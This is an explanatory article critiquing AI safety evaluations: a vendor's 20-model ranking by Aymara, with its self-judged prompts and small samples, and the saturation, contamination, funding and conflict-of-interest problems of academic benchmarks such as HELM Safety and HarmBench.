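*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* is a vendor's ranking that looks like academic work, with a methods section, statistical tests and an acknowledgement of its funder, Halcyon. Its author works for Aymara, whose product both wrote the prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies, and judged the responses. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

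The paper is more open than many vendor reports. It prints the full text of all ten policies, the code that generated the prompts, and the extra instructions and examples the author added for some policies. Readers can see, for example, that the impersonation policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. A model that wrote a harmless parody of a politician's speech would break this policy, though many developers would allow such a parody. This may help explain why models averaged only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, compared with 95.7% on misinformation.

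Rerunning the code would not be an independent check, because it uses Aymara's software to write the prompts and judge the responses. The sample is also small. A score of 86% on 250 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, and the margin for a single policy, tested with 25 prompts, can reach 20 points.

The paper also claims to be "the most comprehensive cross-model comparison to date", although HELM Safety had covered 24 models with far more prompts eight months earlier. Readers should treat the paper as an unusually well-documented vendor ranking and look for an academic result before relying on its order of models.

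### Weaknesses of academic benchmarks

Academic benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. Stanford AIMS Lab marks all five parts of HELM Safety, first published between 2021 and 2024, as saturated. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, so the benchmark can still identify weak models, but it does little to separate the best ones.

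Public prompts can end up in training data, though EuroSafeAI's results suggest that memorised wording isn't a large problem. Emmerson and colleagues tested the 18 models on each item both as published and reworded. Rewording lowered the average score by only 0.4 points, and the largest drop was 3.1 points, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, a model trained on many variations of the same requests would pass this check.

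Money is a more basic problem. Querying dozens of proprietary models every month is expensive, and universities reward new papers more than the upkeep of old leaderboards. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. HELM has moved to volunteer maintenance, and Stanford CRFM says the maintainers no longer have the capacity to support research collaborations. Emmerson and colleagues also write that broader coverage would need more resources.

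Academics also have ties to industry. Percy Liang, who co-wrote HELM Safety, co-founded Together AI, which hosts open-weight models and benefits when companies trust those models. Anthropic, whose models HELM ranks, created one of HELM Safety's five test sets. This doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 on that set and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00.
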